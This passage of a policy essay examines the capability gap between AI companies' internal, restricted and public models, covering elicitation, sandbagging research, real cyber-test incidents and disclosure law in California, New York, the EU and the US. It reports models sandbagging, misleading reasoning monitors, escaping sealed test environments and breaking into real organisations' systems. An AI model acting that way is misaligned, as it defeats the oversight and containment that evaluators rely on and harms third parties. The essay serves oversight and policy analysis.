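The first step can also fail. If testers didn't find the stronger model's limit, a company can't use that limit to judge the weaker one. Suppose Mythos 5 could do a dangerous task with better prompting, but nobody had discovered how. A judgement about Opus 5 that relied on Mythos 5 would repeat the mistake and add no independent evidence. Occasionally testing a weaker model in full would be a useful check on the method.

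A limit on a model's ability also doesn't show how the model tends to behave, so a developer can't infer that a model is well behaved from a test of a stronger or weaker relative. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic simulated the one involving Mythos 5 and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and the newer, stronger Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

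The risk also depends on each product's filters. When Opus 5 launched, its filters allowed it to look for flaws in source code, while Fable 5's still blocked that work. A customer could therefore get more help with it from Opus 5, supposedly the weaker model. The inherited limit applies to what a model can do, so a company still has to work out which of those abilities customers can use.

### Can testers find ability that a model hides?

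Besides filters, refusals and lack of effort, testers could face a model that does badly on purpose. Researchers study this by training models to hide a skill and then checking whether someone else can find it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do their best only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden skill without the password. This was encouraging for developers, who can fine-tune their own models, but it did not show that a tester could tell a locked model from an ordinary weak one just by asking questions.

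*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team could question the models, examine their internal activity, or train them further to see whether their scores jumped. It couldn't reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

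Probes of the models' activations showed more promise than the other methods, but other behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could mislead a simple probe. For now, the researchers recommend that developers train a model on tasks like those in the test before measuring it. This training may remove sandbagging even if nobody has detected any, but the researchers say more work is needed to make sure it is effective.

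This is a problem for anyone who can reach a model only through its public interface. Customers usually can't train the model or inspect its activations, and training wouldn't remove a classifier that runs outside the model. The red team's models were built for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how common sandbagging is in commercial models. It does mean that an ordinary-looking low score is poor evidence that a model has no hidden skill.

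Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sign of sandbagging in Mythos 5 or Opus 5. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the incidents, they caught all but the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

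### Who gets to see more?

Different testers can answer different questions because companies give them different access:

| Tester | What it could use | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, before launch | Fable 5 with its filters and fallback | What customers would get |
| METR, before launch | A snapshot of Mythos 5 through the API, with some background from Anthropic | What the model could do, up to the difficulty of the tasks |
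| AISI, in July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber classifiers off | What the models could do on a simulated network |
| METR, after the incidents | Transcripts of tests, and staff free to share confidential information | How the models had behaved in Anthropic's own testing |

Artificial Analysis ran its main index on Fable 5 before the public could use the model, but about 8% of the tasks still went to Opus 4.8. The published score of 64.9 includes those answers. A shorter test without filters would have shown more about the stronger model, though it would have been less representative of the public product.

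METR's later agreement with Anthropic goes much further. It covers an independent investigation of the cyber incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so Anthropic can't share only the ones that look relevant. OpenAI has also introduced embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company.

Preparing for an outside investigator has already proved useful. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

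Deeper access is still limited to researchers the company approves, and it can't replace tests of the public version. Even if METR learned exactly what Mythos 5 can do, it might still not know how often Fable 5 interrupts an accountant or a biology student.

### When models under test reached real systems

Testing unfiltered models has its own dangers. In Anthropic's four incidents, models attempted capture-the-flag challenges in practice environments built by Irregular, a security testing firm. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident in an environment run by Irregular. Several OpenAI models had also escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems.

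UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It counted 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

A test of Fable 5 would probably have revealed none of this. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That would have protected the organisations involved, but it would also have hidden how recklessly the underlying model could act. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary customers experience, but they strongly support testing a model both with and without its safeguards.

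They also raise doubts about what the scores meant. A practice challenge is meant to test whether a model can break into a particular system. If the model can reach real websites, or if the challenge has no solution inside its boundaries, the score reflects both hacking skill and willingness to ignore limits. The pre-release checks had given no warning, and Anthropic admitted that it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

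The company's interpretation of its own tests also became less favourable to the model within weeks. In July it thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, in which models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little as the evidence of a real environment became clearer, until that evidence was unambiguous.

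Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under stricter rules, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before starting, partners should have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge can be solved. Every prompt should state which systems are off limits, and a monitor should end any run that crosses that boundary. By default, the environment should have no internet access.

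The last rule can make tests less accurate. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model may do worse in a sealed environment than it would for a real attacker. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the limits set for it. The rules don't apply to people testing Fable 5 with its filters on, so the public version remains the easiest to test. A small research group that wants to measure the unfiltered model now needs Anthropic's permission, a secure test environment and constant monitoring.

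## What must a company disclose about the gap?

Outsiders who can't test a company's strongest model depend on what the company publishes about it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including two that no customer could use. Anthropic rated the stronger of the two, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

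Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily, although "exploratory" may suggest a model kept for experiments. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), they used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi picked out two measurements of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, a lead Zvi equates to about a month of progress. The difference could be noise, because Mythos 5's own score is uncertain by about four points in either direction. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Zvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal tool a full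 set of general skills. If so, the gap was small for most work and much larger for building the next model.

Anthropic was unsure how strong its own models had become. It thought AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but it was less confident of this than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The report was also out of date when it appeared, since it covered events only up to 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE, such reports come out every three to six months. If staff began using a new model just after one cutoff date, the public might not hear of it for seven months, with six until the next cutoff and one until publication. At Zvi's rate of 1.5 points a month, the index could rise by about ten points in that time. In September, Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as configurations of its "latest and most capable" model.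 The executive summary of their system card doesn't mention Model 2, so someone who read only the summary couldn't tell whether staff had anything better.

Another disclosure concerned Anthropic's contractors. The company introduced filters against biological weapons work in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For those eleven months, contractors had a less restricted version than the public did, and outsiders had no way of knowing.

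OpenAI has described its internal safeguards in more detail than its staff's early access to models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, in a section on internal deployment, that the company's risk framework required safeguards even before release. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved copies, tightened access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was restricted for a period before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The section gives no dates, so it doesn't show how long staff had Astra before customers did. OpenAI published it on launch day, when the gap was already closing.

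### What the rules reach

Few rules required these disclosures. The main ones treat a model used only inside a company very differently from one offered to even a handful of customers:

| Rule | Model used only inside the company | Restricted version for vetted customers | Notice to a user whose answer was weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, sent to a state office | Public report at release | Not required |
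| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, sent to a state office | Public report at release | Not required |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Disputed | Report to the European Commission, if offered in the EU | Not required |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing required | Voluntary early access for the government | Not required |

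### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

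Companies have to publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a model, which section 22757.11(e) defines as letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Employees are not third parties, so Anthropic could use Model 2 indefinitely without publishing a report on it. Giving a model to METR for testing wouldn't count as deployment either, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners probably did count, since they used it to secure their own software.

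Section 22757.12(c) lists what the report must contain, including the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions". A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The developer doesn't have to compare the public version with the restricted one. Anthropic says in its system cards which version it used for each test, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

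Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Section 22757.13 keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. The legislature had considered more openness. An outline by Stanford Law School (2025) of an August 2025 draft lists a provision on publishing assessments of internal use.

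The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what Fable 5's filters are meant to prevent. Under section 22757.11(c), the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a person gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. A developer could therefore assess every catastrophic risk the law recognises and still leave out most of the cybersecurity difference between its public and restricted versions.

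The law also doesn't give users a right to know that a particular answer was weakened. Fable 5's original hidden limit on AI research was arguably a generally applicable restriction, which would belong in the transparency report. But Anthropic had already disclosed it in the system card, and that may well have been enough. Section 22757.12(e) forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework. General consumer law, such as the US ban on deceptive business practices, might protect a customer who paid for full-strength answers and secretly received worse ones. A court would have to decide whether a paragraph in the 319-page system card was sufficient warning.

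A company can add to its legal duties by making promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to comply with it. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a civil penalty. Anthropic, however, uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, while its commitment to publish risk findings is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless the Frontier Compliance Framework repeats that commitment, California may not be able to penalise Anthropic for dropping it.

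The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company classed as a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Whistleblower protection may be a stronger check. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who go to the attorney general because they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It would not protect an employee who only thought the public should know how good Model 2 was.

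### New York

New York passed the RAISE Act and then largely rewrote it to match California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines "deploy" as California's law does (section 1420(5)) and requires the same contents in the transparency report (section 1421(3)). From 2027, companies must therefore publish a report for restricted versions but not for internal models.

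The differences are mostly in how much control the state has. Under section 1422(2), the developer still submits summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule. That office can share the summaries with other government bodies. The summaries are meant to be exempt from public disclosure, but section 1422(6) cites the wrong section when it creates the exemption, which may lead to legal disputes. Penalties for repeat violations rise to $3 million.

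The disclosure statement required by Section 1428 covers a large developer's names, address, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. A large developer must file the statement to develop or operate a frontier model in New York, so the requirement appears to apply to internal models too.

New York could still go further without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking powers as broad. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to tell the public roughly how far internal models were ahead of public ones, as long as it revealed no trade secrets and did not endanger security.

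### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which under Article 3 means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business. Offering a restricted version to a few European banks would qualify, even if they paid nothing, but offering it only to American organisations would not. Article 55 gives companies extra duties for the most powerful models, including evaluating them, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents.

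The Act is less clear about internal models. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at its start, would exempt a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Model 2 wrote code and generated training data. If either went into a product that Anthropic sells in Europe, a regulator could argue that the internal process was essential to that product. Anthropic could reply that its engineers could have done the work with Mythos 5, only more slowly.

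The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter comes closest of all these rules to requiring a description of the gap. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's report on a model must describe the versions the company offers or uses, how their risks and safeguards differ, and how the company uses the model to develop other models. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, the public gets at most a summary, and the company can remove sensitive details from it. In a comparison with SB 53, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that California requires disclosure to the public, while the EU requires it to regulators.

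Neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to notify users when it weakens an answer. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model is answering. Under Article 53, companies must also provide documentation that gives businesses building on a model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. A permanent hidden limit would presumably belong in that documentation, but those businesses would not learn which requests it affected.

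Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, these powers are a far more serious threat than California's $1 million penalty.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal testing?

The first major test of these powers may come from the incidents in which models under evaluation broke into real systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

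The lawyers' argument relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The argument is strongest for an unreleased model, such as the one involved in one of Anthropic's breaches. It is weaker for a model that customers were already using, because further testing doesn't take that model off the market.

The Commission could point to the end of the same paragraph, which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But Article 3 defines this roughly as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory. Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration mistake, so nobody had planned a trial. The wording therefore allows a reading in which a company has more obligations for a carefully planned real-world trial than for an accidental break-in, though that would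 be odd. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers to address risks that arise during a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

The answer will matter for the capability gap as well as for hacking. If the exemption lasts until release, a company that never sold a model like Model 2 could use it for years without any obligation to the Commission. If the exemption depends on what the company is doing with the model, it would probably end once hundreds of engineers were using the model for their daily work. Article 2(6), a separate exemption for models built solely for scientific research, would be hard to claim for such a model.

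### The federal government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the US government early access to strong models, but only if developers agree. The government is to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber skills and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out. Trump had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier over fears that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported.

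The order builds on voluntary agreements that several developers had made with CAISI, the government's testing centre. EY dates those agreements to 5 May. Because the 30 days end with a release, the arrangement suits a model like Mythos 5 much better than one like Model 2. The tests are classified, so the public learns little from them even when a company takes part.

The first release of GPT-5.6 showed how much a voluntary process can influence a company. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners and delayed wider access at the government's request. The government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" that should not become the long-term default.

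OpenAI announced that the government had asked for the delay, so customers knew that a stronger model existed and why they couldn't have it. No rule required OpenAI to tell them. A company that received a similar request about an unannounced model could comply without saying anything.

Members of Congress can write to a company asking it to disclose more, but the company doesn't have to answer. On 2 September, Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a second letter about its cyber incidents, complaining that the company had not fully answered the first. The unanswered questions included which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

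Federal action could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal bill could end the confidential reports on internal models without replacing them.

### Publishing reports on internal models

California and New York are already due to receive summaries of internal risk assessments. The simplest reform would be to publish a version of those summaries. A more useful rule would also require facts. Within 30 days of giving a model to a large share of its staff, a company might have to publish the date staff got access, their main uses for the model, and its scores on a few standard tests next to those of the public version.

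Such a rule would have changed little for Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, so Anthropic would have had to report the model by 26 March, 12 days before announcing it on 7 April. The rule would matter much more for a model that a company never meant to announce.

Disclosing the gap would probably do little to help ordinary attackers. They don't have access to the stronger model, and knowing its score on a hacking test wouldn't show them how to hack. Defenders would get some warning of what public models might be able to do a few months later.

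Theft is a more serious concern, because disclosure could help a foreign intelligence service decide which company's weights to steal. But Anthropic evidently thought it could safely reveal that Model 2 existed, roughly how good it was and that staff used it heavily. A report doesn't need to say where the weights are, how large the model is or who has access. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents to protect security and trade secrets, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

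Redaction does less to keep a disclosure from speeding up rivals. A competitor can't copy a model from its test scores, but it can learn from them that a certain level is achievable and decide to hurry. In the Axios story on Model 2, an AI analyst was already suggesting that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if its competitors slowed down and it didn't. This objection is hard to answer because the public needs the same fact that would speed up the race. Competitors probably assume that every leading company has something better in-house, which limits the damage, but an exact figure could still push them to move faster.

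Competition is also a reason to make such reports compulsory. Anthropic got headlines about rising risk because it published a long account of its own problems. A company that published nothing would have avoided those headlines. Zvi was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them for revealing alarming things that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. Companies may stop volunteering such information if it puts them at a disadvantage to less candid competitors.

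### Telling users about every weakened answer

Anthropic already tells users of its apps when a request to Fable 5 is sent to an older model, and it abandoned its hidden limit after a day of protest. A law could require at least this much disclosure from every company. It would need to cover steering vectors, altered prompts and other ways of weakening a model's answers, or companies could avoid the rule by using those instead of switching models.

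The notice would also have to reach the person using the model, and many people use these models through another company's product. If the developer of a medical records program turns on automatic fallback, the program is notified when an older model answers, but the doctor may never see that notice. A rule that applied only to Anthropic or OpenAI would leave out these users.

Attackers can use notices to work out what triggers a filter, and people copying the model can use them to discard the weaker answers. Delaying the notices would reduce both problems. Suppose an attacker needs 100 attempts to get past a filter. With instant notices, this might take an afternoon. If each notice arrived a day late, it would take more than three months. Running many accounts would help only partly, because each attempt builds on the result of the last. People copying the model would still get the information,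 but they would have to wait a day to clean up their data.

But delaying the notice also hurts honest users, who may act on a deliberately poor answer before the notice arrives. Instant notice seems right wherever a misleading answer could do serious harm, as in most work in cybersecurity and biology. For other subjects, a company could send each customer a weekly count of weakened answers by category. A customer who saw that the company had weakened its answers to 40 of 1,000 requests could ask for a review or change supplier, while an attacker would learn very little about any single prompt.

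### An outside audit of the gap

The reliability of reports and notices depends on the company that writes them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires developers only to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, and they can involve none. The EU's Code goes further by asking signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

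An auditor could measure the gap by running the same tests on the company's strongest internal model, its restricted version and its public version. If their scores are I, R and P, the total gap is:

I − P = (I − R) + (R − P)

Suppose the scores are 90, 82 and 60. The unreleased model accounts for 8 points of the gap, and the limits on the public version account for the other 22. The company could remove the 22-point gap overnight by changing its filters, and vetted customers already have access without those limits. Nobody outside the company can use the unreleased model. If the company published only the total gap of 30 points, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the unreleased model, which matters a great deal to someone worried about a company's private lead.

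In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but thought the evidence in the original report was too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also covered later evidence, and recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff use the models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report too, but had not done so when Zvi wrote about the report. He thought it should next time.

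Auditors would face some of the same measurement problems as the companies. If a test is too easy, all three versions will score close to 100% and the gap will seem to disappear. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Besides test scores, auditors would therefore need to see how staff use a model and how much faster they work with it.

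Such access would show auditors many of the company's most valuable secrets, and each auditor would be another possible source of leaks. Embedding a few vetted people inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, reduces this danger but leaves the company some control over what they publish. Anthropic described one way to limit that control in its risk report on Mythos Preview. It redacted passages that were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the model, but planned to show the full passages to some outside reviewers and ask whether each redaction was appropriate. A law could require the reviewers' answers to be public, so that companies could still keep secrets without being the only judges of whether they needed to.
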